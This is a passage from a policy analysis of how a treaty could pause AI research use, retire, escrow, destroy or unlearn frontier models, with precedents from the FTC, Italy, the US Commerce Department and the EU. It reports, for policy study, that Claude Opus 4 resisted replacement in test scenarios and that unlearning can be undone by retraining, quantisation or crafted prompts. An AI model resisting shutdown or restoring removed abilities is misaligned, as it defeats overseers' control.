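A narrower rule would let companies run a model for anything except AI research, but deciding what counts as AI research is hard. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a limit on recursive self-improvement. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the essay points out that companies have for years used AI to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. A ban on all such help would cover a good deal of ordinary programming, but no current work would be affected if the ban applied only to AI that builds its successor with no human involvement.

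Enforcement would be easiest inside a company like Model A's. Anthropic already uses an automatic monitor to check every action of its internal research agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A regulator could require a similar monitor to block AI research, but the regulator would have to trust a system that the company built and runs. It also could not use such a monitor on an open-weight model.

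**Amodei's waiting period.** On 30 November Amodei proposed a waiting period instead. For the first 60 to 90 days, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, for its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

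The post by annawang, which appeared before Amodei's proposal, shows how legislators could draft such a rule. A developer would file a hash of each version of the weights with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. This waiting period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer could keep training the same weights during the wait, because a pause in training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing harm.

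Two groups have estimated how much time the wait would add. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's model of how AI progress might accelerate.

| Length of the wait | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
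|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 126 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) |

The two sets of figures come from the same family of models, so their agreement adds little confidence, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Short delays make sense, though, because while a new model waits, researchers can keep using the best one that has finished its wait, which is only slightly worse. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast". Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait, and would also cap the computation that companies use for AI research.

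The proposal has a more basic gap under an agreement that stops new training, because it delays the use of new models and the agreement would allow few new models stronger than the old ones. The delay for Model A would end within three months, and the model could then be used for AI research for as long as the agreement lasted. Under a training ban, the rule would have to bar research use permanently or until a regulator is satisfied with the evidence on safety.

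Another principle in Amodei's essay could reach further. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for these thresholds, which an agency would set. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so a case-by-case system could officially approve risky work. The weaknesses of capability tests support this objection. But using tests to block a model that has already shown a dangerous ability is sounder than using them to certify that a model is safe.

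### The case against any pause

Amodei is also a good source for the opposing view, since few people who take the risks so seriously reject a pause so firmly. The new essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely. The earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), makes the second reason personal. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If AI could bring such cures forward, a decade-long pause would lead to deaths that earlier cures could have prevented, and the people who died would not know that the pause was responsible.

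Other opponents distrust the regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan gives officials a kill switch over AI without any check on those officials. Le Pogam adds that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents write them. An agreement that exempts existing models would be especially open to the second complaint, because it would protect the few companies that already own large models. Ghaffary reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

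The argument about authoritarian states is a strong objection to one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that also binds China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei whether a pause that included everyone would be acceptable. Amodei's essay leaves that open and gives no detailed reason for believing that developers can build AI safely, although he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would pause as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate a deal.

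The argument about lost benefits is stronger against withdrawing old models than against banning new training. A training ban would deny people an unknown number of future cures and products, while a withdrawal would take away something they already use. Yet opponents of a pause need not oppose every withdrawal. In June, Amodei wrote that governments should have the release of an unsafe model "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Reversing a release means taking an existing model out of service.

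### What withdrawal would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that even MIRI's draft, which leaves old models running, would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Withdrawing those models would add to the costs. A firm that had built its customer service on Model A would have to move to a weaker model, test everything again and perhaps rehire staff. The loss depends on the gap in capability between the withdrawn model and the best one still allowed. If a treaty withdrew every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP together, that gap would be wide, and all the customers would need replacements at the same time. Withdrawing one model that had failed a safety test would cost far less, since rival models could do most of its work.

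Retiring existing models could weaken cyber defence. Defenders use capable models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A treaty can switch off a company's model but not the open-weight copies that criminals already have. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of model performance, according to Freedom Bunker. That index does not measure hacking, so the gap in hacking ability may be larger. Still, a rule that removed only closed models could leave attackers better equipped than the defenders of hospitals and banks.

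Withdrawing existing models would also slow safety research. Anthropic reported that safety work accounted for about 6% of the computation it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July, but about 12% of the computation in the part of that research driven by AI. By that measure, safety research relied on AI-driven computation about twice as much as the company's AI research did on average, so withdrawal would slow it more than other research there. Researchers who study how models deceive or resist control also need the models themselves, and destroying the most worrying ones would remove those most useful to study.

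Companies could avoid part of this by limiting a model to a short list of users, as Anthropic does by offering Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. But access controls can fail. When Anthropic withheld an earlier version, Mythos Preview, from the public in April because it was so good at exploiting software flaws, a group on the chat service Discord gained access to it on the first day, Freedom Bunker reports. Model A's owner could likewise keep the weights for defenders and safety researchers, but as long as the weights existed, somebody could steal them or put them back into service.

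## What does it mean to retire a model?

AI companies often retire models, but this usually means only that customers can no longer use them. If an agreement required an owner to "retire" a model without defining the term, the owner could stop selling access, keep the weights, go on using the model for its own research and resume sales a year later. A clause meant to do more than end customer access has to specify the steps it requires.

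### The steps of retirement

| Step | What it achieves | How the owner could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| End public access | Removes the model from apps that anyone can use | Switch it back on |
| End paid access | Cuts off businesses and their software as well | Switch it back on |
| End internal use | Stops the owner's staff and agents from running it | Load the weights onto chips again |
| Seal the weights in escrow | Leaves the only copy with a custodian | Get the custodian's consent, or use a hidden copy |
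| Remove a dangerous ability | Keeps the model in service without that ability | In most cases, train it a little more |
| Destroy the weights | Leaves nothing to run, if no copy survives | Train the model again from scratch |

Companies' published notices cover public and paid access. For Model A, ending internal use would matter more, because the worry is how much AI research the model can do inside the company.

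Escrow means an independent custodian holds something until agreed conditions arise. The owner would encrypt the weights, hand them over and delete its own copies. The parties could split the decryption key among the owner, the international technical body and another state, so that at least two of them would have to agree before anyone could run the model. Storage would cost almost nothing, because a trillion weights stored as 16-bit numbers take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. A treaty that bans possession, as Miotti's does, would have to exempt the custodian.

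Destruction is the hardest step to reverse, but an owner who still has the training code and data could train the model again. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half speed could retrain Model A in about 12 days, unless a limit on new training prevented it.

### How companies retire models now

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages. An active model has full support, and a legacy model no longer gets updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic recommends a replacement and normally sets a retirement date. Once the model is retired, requests to it fail.

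Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public in April, has been deprecated since 9 June and still has no retirement date.

OpenAI promises longer notice, at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, though a preview model may get only two weeks. It can move faster if safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and someone complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". The complaint looks fair if these are generally available models, and the dispute shows why a treaty should not rely on notice periods that companies set and interpret themselves.

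A model may remain available after its official retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use it and developers can request access. Anthropic has not promised to do this for other models. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown date.

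Companies retire models quickly even without a treaty. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports 22 retirements at three providers, with a median of 16.4 months between release and retirement. Seventeen of the models lasted less than two years. Companies retire models this fast because they have better ones to sell, and a ban on new training would remove that reason. A treaty that also ended public access to old models after two years would therefore require more of companies than these figures suggest.

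### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users objected, then withdrew it a second time, in stages.

| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | Regular use in ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | Developers' access to the version that ChatGPT had used |
| 3 April 2026 | Use by business and education customers in their custom versions of ChatGPT |
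| 23 October 2026 | Developers' access to the version of May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | Developers' access to the last two dated versions |

The table combines several OpenAI notices. One of them, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, contains the exception for business and education customers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* defines a shut-down model as one that is "no longer accessible", so the company could still keep the weights and use them internally.

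When it announced the February withdrawal, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some users campaigned to keep it. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model sorted them into categories defined by Wu and found that 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Of these, 37% cited trust, emotional support or an existing relationship with the model, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count towards two reasons.

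A smaller study of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found signs of attachment in 27% of them. Neither study shows how common such feelings are among all users, since people who post under a protest hashtag already object. The posts in Wu's study came from only 6,270 accounts, averaging nearly ten each.

The episode is still a warning for negotiators, because a small group of customers got a company to reverse a withdrawal, and a treaty that closed every large model at once would affect far more people. Governments would come under pressure to grant exceptions. Longer notice would make the change easier for customers, but it would also give employees, thieves and the owner more time to hide a copy of the weights. A treaty could deal with both problems by having inspectors secure the weights on the first day and letting the owner serve customers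 under supervision until the deadline.

### What else the clause has to name

A product name is a poor way to identify a model. "GPT-4o" covers several sets of weights, and Wu notes that OpenAI has never offered developers a fixed, dated copy of the last version in ChatGPT. A clause could identify each model by the hash of its weight file. It would also have to cover other material that could bring the model back:

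- **Intermediate checkpoints.** Developers save copies of the weights during training, partly so that they can recover from a fault. If Model A's owner destroyed the final weights but kept a checkpoint from just before the last 0.1% of the training, it could finish the job with 5 x 10^22 FLOP. That would take 1,000 H100s about 14 hours at full speed, and it is below MIRI's cap on further training of old models.
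- **Fine-tuned versions.** These contain nearly everything in the original. OpenAI shuts them down on the same date as the base model. Microsoft's *Model retirements* puts them on a different schedule from the base model, so a treaty cannot assume that the industry has one practice.
- **Distilled models.** These may have much of Model A's ability without sharing any of its weights.
- **Backups.** Automatic systems may hold copies in other buildings or countries, and an engineer who deletes the main file doesn't necessarily delete those.
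- **Copies that other companies hold.** Amazon and Google run Claude models on their own cloud platforms and set their own retirement dates. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left Anthropic's platforms on 19 February 2026 but stayed on Google's for longer. A duty that binds only the developer would miss such hosts, as well as any customer who has received the weights.
- **Training code, data and saved outputs.** With the code and data, the owner could train the model again. With a large store of its outputs, the owner could train a student.

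Requiring companies to destroy training data would often be excessive, because much of it comes from public websites and may also have gone into models that remain legal. Training records also show how much computation the owner used, which inspectors may need to know. Sealing the code and data alongside the weights would preserve this evidence while making it harder to rebuild the model.

### When a descendant counts as the same model

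Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly, which gives the file a new hash. An owner could therefore make a trivial change to a retired model and argue that it is now a different one. A rule based on how the model was made would prevent this, and a regulator could apply it by asking two questions.

A regulator would treat a model as the same as the retired one if its weights were calculated from the retired model's weights. This covers fine-tuning, merging with another model, deleting some of the weights and storing the weights in a different number format. The amount of further training should not matter. The European rule that treats a large enough modification as a new model works for deciding who has to write the documentation, but as a test for retirement it would let an owner avoid the ban by training the retired model further. A compute limit might forbid that extra training,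 but a capability clause on its own would not.

**If not, did the developer deliberately train the new model on the retired model's outputs?** If so, the regulator could presume that the new model is a descendant, and let the developer rebut this with tests showing that the new model lacks the ability that led to the retirement. The question covers only deliberate training because the public web contains a lot of text written by popular models, and almost any new model would otherwise count as a descendant of several old ones.

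If the answer to both questions is no, the ordinary rules for new models apply. The user's modified copy of Model C would count as Model C despite the extra 2 x 10^23 FLOP. If Model A wrote Model B's training examples, the regulator would presume that Model B is a descendant of Model A and test it for the ability to do AI research. Otherwise, Model B would be a new model.

This rule would restrict some harmless descendants, such as a small translation program made by cutting down a retired model. The technical body could grant exceptions, but it should be slow to do so as long as further training can restore abilities that seem to be gone.

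### Reasons to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise listed no exceptions, but the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave now makes one for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. Anthropic also says it will try to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist, and it describes retirement as "potentially a pause". A treaty requiring deletion would therefore override the promise once national law put it into effect. The treaty should also bind whoever takes over the weights if Anthropic closes.

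Research is the most obvious reason to keep the weights. Scientists need old models to compare with newer ones, and Anthropic lists the loss of past models for research among the downsides of retirement. Keeping many models available to the public is expensive because the cost grows roughly in proportion to their number. But researchers don't need a public service, and supervised access to an escrowed copy could be enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* points out that running an old model once a month would take negligible computation.

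The weights may also be evidence. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. As Ku and Siddiqui point out, neither duty requires anyone to keep the model available. By the time someone challenges an automated decision, the model may no longer be available even if the records are.

Running a replacement model is a poor substitute for rerunning the original. Ku and Siddiqui compared decisions on the same 50 cases by Llama 3.3 70B and by GPT-OSS 120B, the replacement that Llama's host recommended. GPT-OSS reversed 19 of Llama's 50 decisions and approved 12% of cases, compared with Llama's 46%. They made this comparison after the data existed, and the two models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the gap. When they ran each model three times on each case, the decisions were inconsistent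 for only about 2% of model-case pairs.

The same applies to a dispute between states. If one government accused another of having kept a forbidden system, and the accused state had already destroyed the weights, nobody could test what the model had been able to do. An agreement could require the weights to be held in escrow until the deadline for complaints had passed, and then destroyed.

Anthropic also gives a more speculative reason, which is that a model might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It interviews models before retirement and records their answers, though it accepts that the setting can bias them. Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about its own retirement were generally neutral. This is weak evidence either way, but escrow, unlike destruction, would make it possible to act on better evidence later.

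Anthropic also sees a safety risk in retirement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it behaved harmfully when the scenario left it no other way to avoid this. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement practices will make such behaviour less likely. But a model that would cause harm to avoid deletion is a strong candidate for deletion, and a treaty could hardly exempt it because of that behaviour.

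For most old models, escrow meets the purpose of a ban with less loss of research and evidence than destruction. Destruction is easiest to justify when a stolen copy could cause a catastrophe, because a custodian can fail and deletion removes that risk for good. Negotiators might then accept that loss.

### Removing an ability and keeping the model

An owner may prefer to remove the banned capability and leave the rest of the model in service, as the American bill envisages. The main technique for this is called unlearning.

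Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge that the owner wants to remove, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and the retain set contains ordinary material. Normal training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction error. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the opposite on the forget set. If L_f is the error on the forget set and L_r the error on the retain set, software looks for weights that minimise

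λL_r − L_f

where λ controls how strongly the method protects the ordinary material. Because L_f can grow without limit, too much of this training can ruin the whole model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces that danger by treating the forget set as examples of bad answers and pushing less hard as the model moves away from them. Other methods disrupt the model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text. K-FADE, the method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), calculates a change to the weights that the owner can store and reapply later.

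All these methods can produce a model that fails a test of the knowledge it was meant to forget. Researchers then check whether the knowledge is gone by training the model a little more. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* did this with 200 training steps of eight examples each. It then tested the models on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxies benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. The models regained nearly all of their original performance, whichever method had been used.

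*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used the same test on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, retraining it on samples from the forget set. *DurableUn* (2026) instead retrained for 50 steps on 200 general instructions unrelated to the forgotten knowledge.

| Experiment | Unlearning method | Score on forgotten knowledge before further training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, three passes over the samples | NPO | 26% | 51% |
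| Same study, 60 samples | NPO | 26% | 63% |
| *DurableUn*, unrelated instructions | Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 43.6% |
| Same study | SalUn | 1.1% | 22.2% |
| Same study | SCRUB | 3.7% | 11.3% |

The two studies use different tests, so their scores are not comparable. The most revealing result is from *Gauss-Newton Unlearning*, where training on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to restore models unlearned with older methods to their original biology scores. General articles could hardly have taught them hazardous biology so quickly, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. K-FADE resisted this better, but training on related, harmless biology papers undid its unlearning too.

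Newer defences reduce how much a model relearns. *Model Immunization* proposes one that limited Zephyr's score to 36%, instead of 63%, after training on 60 samples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had initially forgotten equally well, and found that those treated with its method recovered less knowledge, though still some.

*DurableUn*'s own method had the best score, zero after the 50 steps. But at the same setting the model scored only 4.5% on the material it was supposed to keep, compared with 31.4% at a setting where it forgot much less. The model may have resisted recovery mainly because the unlearning had damaged it in general.

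Some attacks need no further training. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one that finds how unlearning changed a model's internal signals and cancels that change while the model runs. Another searches for text that bypasses the unlearning when added to a prompt. Storing the weights as 4-bit numbers, which people often do to save memory, can also bring knowledge back. In one version of *DurableUn*'s method that changed only a small set of added weights, the 4-bit copy scored 16.9% on the forgotten material.

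These experiments mostly involve small models and narrow factual knowledge, so they are an imperfect guide to Model A. Its dangerous ability is AI research, which draws on programming, mathematics and planning. Removing that ability would probably also remove much of what customers pay for, and it is unclear what text would go in the forget set.

### What "easily" should mean

The first summary of the American bill, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, covered a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. The sponsors dropped that phrase in September, so an owner could perhaps now comply by using an unlearning method that 200 training steps reverse, which the earlier wording would have ruled out.

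But the phrase is too vague to use as it stands. An ability that a specialist can restore in an hour may be out of reach for most people. A broad reading could also cover any capable model that might learn something dangerous from the right examples. "Modified" is unclear too, because some attacks leave the weights unchanged.

Drafters could replace "easily" with a test. The regulator would give a skilled team a fixed amount of computation, relevant training data and freedom to change the prompts, number format and running software. The owner would fail the test if the team restored more than a set share of the original score on questions it had not used for training. Suppose Model A has a trillion weights and the 200 steps use 1,000 tokens per example. The retraining would take about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that requires approval under MIRI's draft, so inspectors would not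 normally hear about it. A testing budget of 10^21 FLOP would allow about a hundred such attempts.

The regulator should repeat the test as attacks improve. This is workable for a closed model because the company could reapply K-FADE's stored change after every update, and customers, who never receive the weights, could not retrain the model without the company's knowledge. The company would also have to destroy or seal the version from before the unlearning, or it could switch back.

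None of this works for Model C. Its developer could publish an unlearned version, but every original copy would still have the ability, and anyone who wanted the ability would have no reason to download the new version.

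## Have governments ever ordered a trained model withdrawn?

Governments have ordered companies to delete trained models, but none has yet made a company destroy a leading general-purpose model. The deletion orders came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and covered specialised models such as face recognition software. Government orders in Italy and the United States forced leading chatbots offline, but the developers kept the weights.

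### Models built on unlawful data

The California company Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of using customers' photos to train face recognition software without their clear consent, and of keeping photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. The FTC brought the case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting the allegations.

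The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric data, such as face images, from users of its app. Everalbum had 90 days to do so and confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law required it to keep something, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, it had to name that law, then delete the material and swear a second statement within 30 days after the requirement ended. Everalbum could still train new face recognition models on photos from users who gave express consent.

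The FTC relied mostly on paperwork to check Everalbum's compliance. The company had to send a sworn report after a year, which the FTC promised to publish, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The FTC could also demand records at ten days' notice, interview staff who agreed to talk and send investigators posing as customers, but the order did not require anyone to search the company's servers for copies. The threat of a perjury charge may be enough to stop a small company from lying, but it would be much less effective if a government wanted the company to lie.

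Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought the Everalbum settlement was the first in which the FTC required a company to delete intellectual property built from unlawfully obtained data. The FTC had made a similar demand in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, but that firm had already collapsed, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. The argument for deleting a model is that it keeps the benefit of its training data after the data is deleted. Google and Facebook had been allowed to keep their algorithms when they settled earlier privacy cases for $170 million and $5 billion, and FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest.

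The FTC has since used the remedy several more times.

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete, besides data |
|---|---|---|
| WW International and Kurbo, 2022 | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without parental consent | Models and algorithms built with that data |
| Ring, 2023 | Staff and contractors could watch customers' private videos | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
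| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition in its shops wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Algorithms and other products built with the images |
| Avast, 2024 | It sold browsing data after promising to protect privacy | Products and algorithms derived from the data |

The Kurbo case was based on the US children's privacy law and came with a $1.5 million penalty. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received its images to delete them and anything built from them, which the Everalbum order does not require.

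These companies all settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC can force an unwilling company to delete a model. The wording would also be hard to apply to a large general-purpose model. Read literally, "in whole or in part" would require deleting a chatbot trained on trillions of words because of a few thousand unlawfully collected emails. A regulator could instead accept unlearning, but a little further training can often reverse it.

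### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. On 30 March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages.

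OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, listed the changes it wanted, including clearer notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on 28 April. Although one of the Garante's complaints was about how OpenAI had trained its models, the company did not have to delete or retrain any of them.

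The order against DeepSeek had less effect. On 30 January 2025 the Garante told the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data, after they replied that they did not operate in Italy and were not subject to European law. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so people in Italy could still download R1 or use a copy hosted by another company. An order against the developer of Model C would also leave copies available.

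### The American directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. American citizens and lawful permanent residents were exempt, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers that day. Its other models stayed available.

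The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

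Anthropic has an interest in that result, but others can check it, whereas the government did not publish its evidence. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If Anthropic's tests are right, the directive removed one product but the ability remained on the market.

Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, letting selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable was back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of misuse. DW reported that Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to a list of conditions.

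Anyone with an account could see that the models were off, but outsiders could not check whether foreign staff had stopped using them. The weights stayed on the servers throughout, and the solution was a better filter around the model.

The Commerce Department often sends confidential "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Before the Anthropic directive, it mostly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the breadth of this letter as unprecedented.

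The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This second power is a strange basis for the rule, because the rule also covered Canadians.

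The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Customers never receive the weights, and Commerce had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce could point to the risk that foreign laboratories will distill the model. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version they run, and the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the US as an export.

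Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the directive and called the damage to its business "existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the court ruled on them.

The directive shows that a government can get a closed model switched off within hours. But Commerce had no statute written for the purpose. It gave no public standard for when it would act, and it used a power over foreigners to deal with a hazard that Americans could also cause. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, and that the restrictions also shut out other countries' AI safety institutes. Anthropic wants any power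 to block unsafe releases to come with a transparent process set out in law. The American bill on superintelligence would give a new department the power to order a system disabled.

### Europe's unused power of recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its market availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask for safety measures only if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, but no such condition applies to a recall.

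This power took effect on 2 August 2026. The article uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

The Commission has not yet used this power. In late August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

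On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents misbehaved, a spokesperson warned that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their models' attacks on other companies (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

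The EU seems unlikely to recall a model soon. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use formal powers only if those fail, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If a company offers safety commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph also considers the office badly understaffed.

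A recall might also leave the developer free to keep using the model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from going on sale, and recalling it means getting it back from the businesses that use it or disabling it there. Neither requires anyone to destroy weights or clearly covers use inside the developer's own laboratory. If the Commission recalled Model A, its owner could comply in Europe and go on using the model for AI research in California.

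### Withdrawal for how a model was made, or for what it can do

The FTC's orders and the Commerce directive had different grounds, so they required different evidence. To enforce the Everalbum order, the FTC needed to know which photos had been used to train which models. The models' abilities did not matter. Everalbum had to delete even a harmless model if it was trained on the photos, but could then build equally capable models with lawful data.

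Commerce objected to what Fable could do, although Anthropic had broken no law in training it. Such an order requires testing the model, and a fair one also requires comparing it with others. The owner may be able to comply by adding a safeguard, as Anthropic did. But if the safeguard is inadequate, letting the owner build an equally capable replacement would defeat the order's purpose.

The EU now has a broader ban based on what systems do. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Because the ban covers use as well as sale, it applies to tools that already existed. Its scope is still hard to define, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January.

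A limit on training computation works more like the FTC's orders, because Model A's training records will show that it is over the limit however it performs on a test. A treaty could borrow much of the Everalbum order, including the "in whole or in part" wording, the 90 days and the sworn statement. But Everalbum allegedly broke the law when it built its models, whereas Model A's owner did not. A general order to give up lawfully built models would therefore face legal objections that the FTC avoided.

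### Would governments have to pay?

The closest current test of the American rule on compensation for taken property concerns bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018 a federal agency classified them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024 because bump stocks did not fit the legal definition of a machine gun.

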